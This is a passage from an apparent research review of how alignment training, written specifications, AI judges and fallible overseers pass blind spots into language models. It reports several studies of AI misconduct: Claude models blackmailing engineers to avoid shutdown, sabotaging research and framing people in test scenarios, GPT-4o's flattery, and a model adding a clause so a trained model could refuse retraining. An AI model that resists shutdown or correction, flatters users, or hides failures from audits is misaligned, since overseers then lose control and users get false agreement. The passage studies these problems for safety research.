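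Models trained on either stories about good AIs or stories about bad ones matched or beat the untouched model on every chat test. If the two kinds of story help about equally, the benefit probably comes from their topic rather than the conduct they recommend. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures makes them more salient to the model. It also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that it tried only one kind of document. The result therefore counts against these particular stories more than against alignment midtraining in general.

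### Close copies of the test and lessons in principle

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues used this failure to compare kinds of training data in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often each one blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

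| Training data | Tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Close copies of the test, screened for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Close copies, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, every example showed an assistant refusing a temptation very similar to those in the test, yet misconduct fell by only a third. Screening the examples with the reward model that Anthropic used in RLHF worked even less well. The reward model was a prior belief formed on one kind of case and applied to another, and Kutasov and colleagues think it was poorly calibrated on how an AI should act in such situations.

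Adding ethical reasoning to the answers nearly eliminated misconduct on the test. However, training on close copies of the test did not improve results on a separate set of automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on such copies can therefore make a failure harder to detect without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

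A model produced the advice data by drafting each answer and then rewriting it using the relevant part of Claude's constitution. Without the rewriting step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The specification had little effect until a model applied it to each answer, so every example also reflects that model's interpretation of the specification.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because the documents were different and the later training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only reasoning.

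### How far the training reaches

Lindsey (2026) gave a more pessimistic assessment on behalf of another Anthropic team in December. *Interpretability team priorities update* states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both assessments can be true, since *Teaching Claude Why* highlights the techniques that worked best, and training on a good dataset can generalize to dissimilar cases even if training on most datasets does not.

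Improvements from training against benchmarks can also extend beyond those benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent worked on one failure and optimised for several benchmarks at once. The strongest methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Training against several different benchmarks may be less likely to produce a narrow fix than training on many copies of one scenario, though this experiment did not isolate that cause.

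A higher weight does not make up for narrow data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on harmful medical advice and tried to stop the harmful behaviour from spreading to other topics. Mixing in about 300 examples of good behaviour did not help. Giving those examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the main task. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its earlier responses on the same examples gave a better trade-off between limiting the spread and learning the task.

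*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) offers a theory of when training carries over to situations it didn't cover. A developer picks some situations and prescribes an action in each. The agent follows its training in those situations. In others, it acts on a bias that it has adjusted to reconcile the training with its original preferences.

In a simple case, the bias is a single number that starts at 10, the ideal is 0, losses are squared, and the old and new biases count equally. If training covers a share $m$ of situations and prescribes an action $d$ away from the ideal, the new bias is

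$$b = 10(1-m) + m\,d$$

Prescribing the ideal action in 10% of situations lowers the bias to 9. Prescribing $-7$ instead lowers it to 8.3, but makes the agent act wrongly in the trained situations. Gao and Wolitzky show that some over-correction is usually optimal when the developer knows what biases are possible. But if the bias can take any form, the agent can fit its training exactly without changing its behavior in other situations. Language models are flexible enough for this to be a concern, and training them on close copies of one test puts little pressure on them to change more broadly.

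### Clauses that conflict

A specification can also fail in the cases it covers, because two clauses may require different responses. To look for such conflicts, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values, and collected answers from twelve models. They checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, with three other models voting as judges.

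The judges faulted all five models on 0.7% of the requests where their answers were similar and 9.7% of those where their answers differed most. A wide range of answers should make it more likely that at least one complies, so if they all fail, the problem is probably in the specification. In one example, the specification told models to assume good intentions but also to avoid providing potentially dangerous information, so both answering and refusing broke a clause.

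If a judge picks clauses at random, the outcome of such a conflict depends on how many clauses support each side. Suppose three clauses favour a cautious answer to a request and one favours a frank answer. The cautious answer wins 75% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them scores it higher by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. By the formula for RLHF, training with $b = 2$ multiplies the odds of the cautious answer by $e^{2\ln 3} = 9$. A model that was evenly split before training will give the cautious answer 90% of the time afterwards.

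If the drafters had split the frank clause into three without changing its meaning, the lead would have been zero. The number of clauses acts as a weight, although nobody intended it to. A judge that reads the whole document avoids this problem, but its judgments then depend on how much weight it gives each clause.

### Cases the authors did not foresee

Rules can produce strange results in situations their writers didn't foresee. Researchers gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and control of an imaginary lift during a deadly epidemic. A couple wanted to go to the lobby despite an order to stay indoors. GPT-4 locked them in the lift because one law forbids a robot from letting people come to harm through inaction.

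Gaps in training data are harder to see than gaps in a text. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems in which users sometimes proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct, so the data fitted the rule "confirm correct answers" and the rule "confirm everything" equally well. After training, the model was more likely to confirm false claims about arithmetic, capital cities and medicine. Every training example would have passed a check for honesty. But the data included no incorrect proposals, so reweighting it could not have separated the two rules.

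The blackmail by Claude 4 models seems to have had a similar cause. Most of their safety data was ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what pretraining text had taught it to expect of AIs. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to the safety training made misconduct fall faster, even though the tools weren't useful for the tasks.

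A specification can also leave open which of several acceptable answers is better. Zhang and colleagues describe a user in a dangerous area who asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges rated every answer as compliant, so a filter based on compliance would have given a bare refusal the same weight as useful advice.

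### The judge's reading

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the three judges agreed. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole OpenAI specification and assessed the same 5,000 responses. Claude flagged 48.1% as violations or unclear cases, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini flagged 36.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%.

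Some of that agreement is luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $P_c$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_c}{1 - P_c}$$

The judges agreed 72% of the time on average. They flagged about 40% of responses on average, and judges who flagged that share at random would agree 52% of the time. This gives a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing Claude with o3 as a filter would reverse the decision on nearly a third of these responses, even with the same specification. The requests were deliberately difficult, so judges would probably agree more often on everyday ones.

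No judge was consistently stricter than the others, so moving a threshold would not reconcile them. One response gave a parent a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. The judge o3 passed it because nothing in it was false, while Claude failed it because omitting well-established theories made it inaccurate. Claude was more lenient on a response about how banks assess loans, where o3 objected to the lack of a disclaimer about financial advice.

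People who judge examples have similar latitude. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this alignment discretion, and finds that reward models can closely reproduce how human annotators rank conflicting principles. Where the specification leaves a gap, whoever judges the examples therefore fills it, and training passes that choice on to the model.

The model that writes the examples also influences what the trained model learns. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted habits that Gemini had acquired through fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed these habits, but dropping the same prompts from the data did not. Traces of the original model's behaviour apparently remained in responses that looked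 harmless, and a filter that compares each response with a specification would miss them.

### Whether gaps become permanent

These experiments show that weighting training data toward a text can move a model's behaviour in the intended direction, sometimes a long way and sometimes only on tests that resemble the data. None of them tested whether flaws in the text become permanent. That would require training a model on a specification with a known flaw, correcting the text, continuing training, and measuring how much of the flaw remains.

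If a judge misreads a clause, the error may persist to some degree, because the judge rejects the responses that would have shown the intended meaning. Anthropic uses Claude to build training data from Claude's constitution, so one model's reading can become the next model's training signal, as in the self-training loops described earlier. The effects Tice and colleagues found also lasted through post-training. However, the effects OpenAI measured were small or absent outside the original questions.

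If training on a specification does not generalise beyond the cases it covers, a bad clause does limited damage, but the model handles unforeseen cases with whatever habits it had before. Training that generalises well leaves fewer cases to those habits, but it also spreads the effects of a bad clause or a misreading further. Getting the specification right therefore matters more as alignment training improves.

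Defenders of written specifications can reply that people can read and correct a text, while a rater's habits show only in careful testing. Anthropic publishes its constitution and the reasons behind it, so outsiders can dispute either. The methods of Zhang and colleagues also make large-scale inspection practical, because requests on which models disagree point to the clauses that need work. In a separate study, He and colleagues revised ambiguous rules and gave judges instructions on how to interpret them. Each change significantly increased agreement across a panel of models on 5,000 scenarios based on real conversations. However, a panel can agree on a reading that the specification's writers never intended.

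An informal report, *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026), shows both the strength and the limits of the reply. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to help create documents that would teach a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause that allowed a model to refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The technique worked for other beliefs, but the trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it was trained on. This is a single anecdote, and the clause may not fully explain the result. Because the clause was in writing, Lundqvist could find and remove it, but only after the experiment had failed.

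Inspection therefore has to cover the prompts, the judges' verdicts and a sample of the finished documents, as well as the specification. It also needs readers who interpret the specification differently from the judges. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors, and a model that helped draft a clause may fail to detect that people read it differently.

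Amending the specification does not change a trained model or the data produced under earlier versions. The developer has to rescore the affected examples, replace the documents that illustrate the old clause, and retrain. This is much easier if the developer has recorded the clause, judge and specification version behind each example's score.

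## How an overseer's blind spots pass into the model

A judge that misreads a clause of a specification makes the same mistake in every case the clause covers. Human raters have blind spots too, and so do the reward models trained on their ratings.

The argument that these errors reach the trained model has four premises: overseers err in consistent directions, the training signal includes their errors along with their good judgements, optimisation favours responses that exploit the errors, and weighting by agreement removes the examples that would have corrected them. If all four hold, the model ends up with the overseer's blind spots, possibly in a stronger form. But experiments where weak models train stronger ones show that a model can avoid some of its overseer's errors.

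### Random and consistent errors

Two overseers might each label 10% of cases wrongly. One makes mistakes at random, so 10% of the labels are wrong in every kind of case. The other gets 91% of labels wrong in one kind of case, which makes up a tenth of the data, and 1% wrong everywhere else. A model that learns the most common label for each kind of case will get every case right if it trains on the first overseer's labels, but a tenth of cases wrong if it trains on the second's. An audit of the overseers' overall accuracy would give both the same score.

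Collecting more labels helps only if most labels are correct for each kind of case. The majority of 101 independent labels is wrong about 2% of the time if each label has a 40% chance of being wrong, and about 98% of the time if that chance is 60%. At 60%, adding more labels makes the majority even more likely to be wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this point in a much stronger argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of their ratings includes the errors. A system that learned the ratings perfectly would give high scores to whatever leads people to err. That conclusion holds for a perfect fit, and how close real training comes to one is an empirical question.

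In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of error on a set of science questions. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations. The teacher classifier could use only some of the activations. It labelled new questions for a student classifier that could use all of them, so the student could reproduce every mistake the teacher made, and it ended up little better than the teacher.

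The researchers then replaced the teacher's labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the teacher's. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third test, they added random flips to a teacher's labels. The student filtered out the added noise and did about as well as the teacher, but no better.

### From raters' preferences to a reward gap

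Sycophancy shows how a consistent error can get from ratings into a reward model. Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. Some responses agree with it and others correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can change the relative reward of the two groups, so the bias that matters is the average log-odds in those comparisons:

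$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing response wins})}{P(\text{correcting response wins})}\right]$$

If data is unlimited and the reward model's form matches the raters' preferences, the average reward for agreeing exceeds that for correcting by exactly $B$. If raters have a 60% chance of choosing the agreeing response in every such comparison, the gap is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. RLHF with $b = 2$ then multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^2 = 2.25$, so a model that agreed with false beliefs 40% of the time before RLHF would agree with them 60% of the time afterward.

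Counting which kind of response wins more often isn't enough, because a few excellent corrections can outweigh many mediocre ones. Suppose 90% of corrections lose to agreeing responses 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so clear that they win 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet $B$ is −0.09, so weak optimisation makes the model slightly less sycophantic.

Real reward models don't fit preferences exactly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the predicted win rates, and suppose that the true and predicted rates all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is then at least

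$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of two percentage points, a bias of 0.41 still guarantees a gap of at least 0.18.

Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since that person is more likely to hold the belief the prompt expresses. Balancing a dataset between opposing opinions would not remove the bias, because raters can favour agreement with users on both sides.

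To see how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues added false beliefs to factual questions, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. For 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues then used best-of-N sampling to test whether the gap predicts behaviour. Drawing more candidates made the chosen response more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. This is good evidence that optimisation follows the reward gap. The evidence that the gap comes from raters is weaker. They prove the link under simplifying assumptions and cite earlier work in which people preferred responses that matched a user's beliefs, but they did not measure $B$ in the ratings behind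 these reward models.

They also derive a correction. Let $m_1$ be the average weight $e^{br}$ of the agreeing responses to a prompt and $m_0$ that of the correcting ones. The developer subtracts from the reward of each agreeing response

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

This makes the two average weights equal, so by the covariance identity the share of agreeing responses does not change. In the example, $m_1/m_0$ is 2.25 and $\lambda$ is 0.41, which brings agreement back from 60% to 40%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one keeps the model closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF.

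The penalty prevents amplification but leaves the starting model's sycophancy in place. It also requires the developer to know which prompts contain false beliefs and which responses agree with them. At scale, a model would have to make those judgements, and optimising against it could exploit its errors. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

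### The GPT-4o update

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how a blind spot can pass through both training and testing. On April 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changing how the model used memory and recent data. The new version was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) dates the rollback for free users to the night of April 28.

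OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened "our primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward model scores a flattering response 0.3 lower than a frank one, while users' ratings score it 0.5 higher. If the ratings have a share $a$ of the total weight, the flattering response gets the higher combined score when $0.5a > 0.3(1-a)$, which happens once $a$ passes 37.5%. Below that share, the ratings can add useful information while training still favours the frank response, but a small increase past it makes training favour the flattering one.

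According to The Decoder, neither the usual evaluations nor the small-scale user tests revealed the model's sycophancy. Some experts had raised concerns about how the model communicated, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. Its user tests partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of judgements that had become a reward signal, so a model that had learned to win quick approval would have scored well on both the tests and the reward.

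Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account does not show how much the ratings contributed. The episode fits the argument about blind spots, except that the error did not become permanent. Complaints from outside the training process reached OpenAI quickly, and the company promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine its training to steer the model away from sycophancy. Users would not have complained about a subtler error that they didn't notice.

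Models can also defer to an overseer who is wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that received feedback on its answers regardless of whether they were correct. When told it was wrong, the model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. The feedback lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points after the first stage of training and by about 9 after preference optimisation, the largest drop. If an overseer wrongly rejects an answer from such a model, the model may supply the answer the overseer expected. That conversation looks like a successful correction, so it could easily pass a filter for training data.

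### How people check a model's answers

An overseer who has already seen a model's answer may judge it less well. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two experiments. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, and most participants could not answer them from their own knowledge. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

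In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after chatting with a model. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting the model's original answers. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. Reading these did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but this half moved less toward the model's answer and, in an exploratory comparison, were more often right when the model was wrong.

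In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw the model's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received research questions the model suggested. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help, so the result is weak evidence on whether better suggestions would improve accuracy.

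Participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, and suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims.

The experiment is stronger evidence that confidence rose than that confirmation bias caused the rise. A wrong answer can include many true statements, and a person who verifies several of them has some reason to trust the rest, especially after hearing that the model is usually right. To isolate confirmation bias, researchers would have to show the same evidence to people who did not know the model's answer. The participants also took some account of what they found, since they moved toward the model's answer less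 when it was wrong.

A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 in the larger groups. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but the difference in spread matters for training. If everyone accepted the model's answers, they would all score 75% and make the same errors. A majority vote would preserve those errors, although it could correct many that people make independently.

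Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with a model had outperformed what either did alone. On factual questions, participants did better when they exchanged fewer messages with the model. This suggests that they answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy would help less as models come to know more than their overseers.

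The paper's broader warning is that an overseer who can guess what a model would claim may be biased before checking anything. For example, someone evaluating whether a generally capable model is aligned may expect a favourable result. The warning extrapolates from two-choice factual questions, and neither experiment tested it.

### What weighting by agreement adds

So far, every label has had the same weight. If labels that agree with a wrong belief get extra weight, a minority of wrong labels can outweigh the correct majority, as in the example with 100 cases. The model can then learn a blind spot that it would not have learned from the same labels with equal weights.

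When the prior belief comes from a reward model trained on the overseers' labels, it tends to match the majority of those labels. If 40% of the labels for some kind of case are wrong, the reward model learns the right answer, and favouring labels that agree with it removes errors. If 60% are wrong, it learns the wrong answer, and the same reweighting removes the 40% that were right, along with any sign that the overseers disagreed. A reward model is most likely to introduce a new error when it applies a rule learned from other cases, such as a preference for long responses.

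Burns and colleagues tried a simple version of this filter, keeping only the 5–20% of labels in each class that a weak teacher was most confident about. The filter helped when the teacher's labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached 70–80%. They did not measure whether it had removed corrections to the teacher's consistent errors. The evidence that weighting entrenches a blind spot therefore comes mostly from the arithmetic and from experiments in which models train on their own predictions.

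### When students outgrow their teachers

In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels does better than the weaker model. Burns and colleagues introduced the experiment as an analogy for people overseeing AI systems more capable than themselves. They train a small model on correct labels, use it to label new examples, and train a larger model on those labels. They also train a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done. The main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

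$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

A value of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means the teacher's errors did not hurt the student's performance.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family of 2023. In almost every setting, students outperformed their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when teacher and student were close in size and almost nothing when the teacher was very small. On the preference data that OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT, students usually recovered only about 10%.

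The last figure is the most relevant to alignment because those judgements steered a real assistant. First training students on the conversations without the preference labels raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. This extra training may have made the relevant concepts easier for the students to use.

The students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the teachers' errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

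Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a similar pattern in theory. They study a teacher fitted by linear regression to a limited sample and a student fitted to the teacher's predictions. Even if the student is no more expressive than the teacher, it outperforms the teacher when the number of labels is in a middle range. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it reproduces the teacher's noise. That noise began as random variation in the teacher's sample, but once the teacher is trained it becomes a consistent error in the labels, so the student cannot average it out with more labels from the same teacher.

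Larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last. Their students had not learned to predict the behaviour of small language models like their teachers, whereas models trained on human writing may become very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones.

In an extreme test, every prompt included the teacher's opinion, phrased as a user saying they thought an answer was correct or incorrect and asking what the model thought. This made copying the teacher trivial, and the share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Users often state their opinions to an assistant in much the same way, so a model could just as easily learn to repeat those.

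Another concern is that the students might have seen similar questions with correct answers in pretraining. In a separate experiment, the researchers used an old image classifier, with 56.6% accuracy, to train a classifier on top of a vision model that had never seen any labels. The student reached 64.2%, so a student can correct its teacher without having seen the answers before. When trained on correct labels, it reached 74.9%.

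### Strengthening the student's own beliefs

Burns and colleagues recovered much more of the gap on language questions by training the student partly on its own predictions. For a yes-or-no question, let $f$ be the student's probability of "yes" and $f_w$ the teacher's. The student's own prediction $\hat f$ is 1 if $f$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The *confidence loss* is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

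where CE is the usual cross-entropy loss. Minimising it is the same as training the student toward a blend of the two predictions, $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f$. The constant $\alpha$ rises from 0 to its final value over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn from the teacher what the task is. The final value is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

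Suppose the correct answer is "yes", the teacher gives it a probability of only 30%, and a large student predicts it. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target for "yes" is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 = 0.825$, so training reinforces the student's correct answer despite the teacher's mistake. If instead the teacher gives "yes" 70% and the student predicts "no", the target is $0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.175$, so training reinforces the student's mistake.

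The confidence loss is thus a form of weighting by agreement, with the student's current predictions as the prior belief. It helps when the student is right more often than the teacher on the questions where they disagree. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. This gain came, as intended, from the student copying fewer of the teacher's errors. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it.

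The method also assumes that the balance between the answers is known. The threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which suited these tests because their classes were about equally common. Burns and colleagues consider this practical only for questions with few possible answers.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight improvement from the confidence loss, but it tested a much weaker version, with $\alpha$ set to 0.2 because small batches made the student's predictions less stable. Large gains evidently require giving the student's beliefs a lot of influence, which is also the riskiest choice when those beliefs are wrong.

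Even with such methods, students generally do worse than models trained on correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes using a teacher's internal activations to learn when to trust it, on the grounds that they can contain information about correctness even when the final answer is wrong. It also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can make a student fail completely when the new data differ from the data the teacher was trained on.

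### Errors the teacher did not make

A student that departs from its teacher may also make new errors. Let $R_t$ and $R_s$ be the average squared errors of the teacher and the student, and let $M$ be the average squared difference between their predictions. A derivation in Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, gives

$$R_s = R_t - M - 2c$$

Here $c$ is the average of (truth − student) × (student − teacher). It is positive if the student has moved from the teacher toward the truth without reaching it, and negative if the student has moved away from the truth or past it.

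The amount by which a student disagrees with its teacher doesn't show whether the student has corrected the teacher. Suppose the true value is 1 and the teacher predicts 0.4, for a squared error of 0.36. Students that predict 0.8 and 0 both differ from the teacher by 0.4, but the first has a squared error of 0.04 and the second has a squared error of 1.

Osooli and colleagues looked for cases where the student is confidently wrong and the teacher is unsure. They compared pairs of responses and counted the cases where the student scored the better response below 0.25 and the teacher scored it between 0.25 and 0.75. They call these cases the teacher's blind spots, although the teacher is uncertain in them rather than consistently wrong, so the student could not have copied its confidence from the teacher.

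They trained Llama models on two datasets of preferences about harmless behaviour, using four combinations of teacher and student training methods on each. Such cases made up between 0.2% and 46% of the students' errors. The 46% came from training both teacher and student with reinforcement learning on one dataset. On the other dataset, the share was highest when the teacher was trained by ordinary fine-tuning and the student by reinforcement learning.

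The share of such errors was higher when the student's scores varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings. Osooli and colleagues suggest using this variation as an early warning. Part of the relationship probably follows from the definitions, because a student whose scores all stay near 0.5 can't be confidently wrong. With only eight settings, the correlation is also weak evidence about other models. The results do show that a student's errors can come from its own tendencies where the teacher gives it little guidance, so improving the teacher's confident judgements would not remove all of them.

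### Telling the model how its evaluator errs

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest which errors a model is likely to correct. If a pretrained model already has a clear concept of the intended behaviour, that concept may be the simplest explanation of the feedback, and scattered mistakes will not fit it. But if a simple unwanted rule, such as "agree with the user", explains a lot of the feedback, simplicity bias makes the model more likely to learn that rule. Harris and colleagues did not test this account directly, though it fits Burns and colleagues' experiments with random and easily copied errors.

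The proposed remedy is to describe the evaluator, including their flaws, in each training prompt, and to describe an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. This is meant to teach the model to associate the flaws in the feedback with the evaluators who have them, so that it doesn't reproduce those flaws when the description changes.

In one experiment, a user proposed an answer to an addition problem and the model had to say whether it was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and $s$ points for agreeing. The researchers varied $s$ from 0.5 to 1.5 and stated in the prompt how easily the evaluator was swayed. If the values of $s$ are evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting it, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer honesty to constant agreement unless the prompt describes the evaluator. With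 that description, the model can learn that correcting the user earns more points when the evaluator is hard to sway.

Models trained without the descriptions accepted 47.9% of wrong answers, compared with 21.6% for models trained with them and then told that the evaluator could not be swayed at all. Randomly shuffled descriptions had no benefit, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement. However, three of the nine training runs did not overcome the original model's sycophancy.

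In the other experiment, a model trained on political articles with four different slants. When its training prompts named the slant and the final prompt asked for an unbiased article, 64.8% of its responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% without the labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the method reversed less than half the drop. Claude models wrote the training articles and scored the results, which may have influenced the scores.

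In both experiments, the researchers had put the flaws into the feedback themselves and could describe them. A developer could also use the method for known tendencies, such as raters' preference for agreement, but not for a blind spot that nobody has noticed, because the method needs a description of the flaw.

### What decides between inheriting and correcting

A simplified calculation combines several of these conditions. Suppose a student starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the right rule for some kind of case. It treats every label as having a 75% chance of being right, so each label triples the odds in favour of the rule it supports. The table shows roughly how many labels it takes for the student to favour the wrong rule.

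| Share of labels that are wrong | Equal weights | Double weight on the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | never | never |
| 40% | never | 32 |
| 60% | 32 | 8 |
| 91% | 8 | 4 |

The experiments show a similar pattern, although neural networks don't update their beliefs this neatly. A student with a strong, correct starting belief can resist a consistently mistaken overseer for a while, which would explain why accuracy sometimes peaks early in training and then falls. If most labels are wrong, more data eventually overcome the starting belief. Giving more weight to labels that agree with the overseer's mistake makes this happen sooner, and can overcome the student's correct belief even when most labels are right.

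The calculation leaves out how easily the student can detect a pattern in the overseer's errors. If the wrong labels depend on a visible feature, such as length or a user's stated opinion, a flexible student can learn that pattern as a separate rule and apply it to new cases. Without a detectable pattern, the student can only memorise the wrong labels one by one.

A method like the confidence loss also assumes that the student's starting beliefs are right. Many models do start with good beliefs about arithmetic or common facts, because these appear often in their training text. There is less reason to expect this for questions that people tend to get wrong, since the same mistakes appear in that text. On those questions the overseer and the student may share a blind spot, and the method would make it worse.

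Evidence from another source can help in such cases. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (2026) trained a small model to recognise misconceptions in pupils' explanations, using a larger teacher and verified labels. It gave the verified labels more weight where the teacher was confidently wrong. The small model matched or surpassed its teacher, which the paper attributes partly to this weighting and partly to a careful choice of examples. But the method requires verified labels where the teacher fails, and an overseer unaware of a blind spot has no particular reason to collect them there.

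## Testing whether an error has been entrenched

After a weighted training run, a developer needs to know whether the weights removed bad data or protected a mistake. Overall accuracy can be good in either case. A more informative test is to collect cases that contradict the prior beliefs, report accuracy on them separately, audit what the weights suppressed, retrain under different conditions, and measure how much correct evidence it takes to change the model.

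### Step 1: Collect contrary cases with independent labels

The correct answers in the test set must come from a source that had no part in setting the weights. If a reward model set the weights, the answers can't come from that model or the ratings it was trained on. Better sources are programs that check answers, measured outcomes, and experts who research each question without seeing the model's answer or the agreement score.

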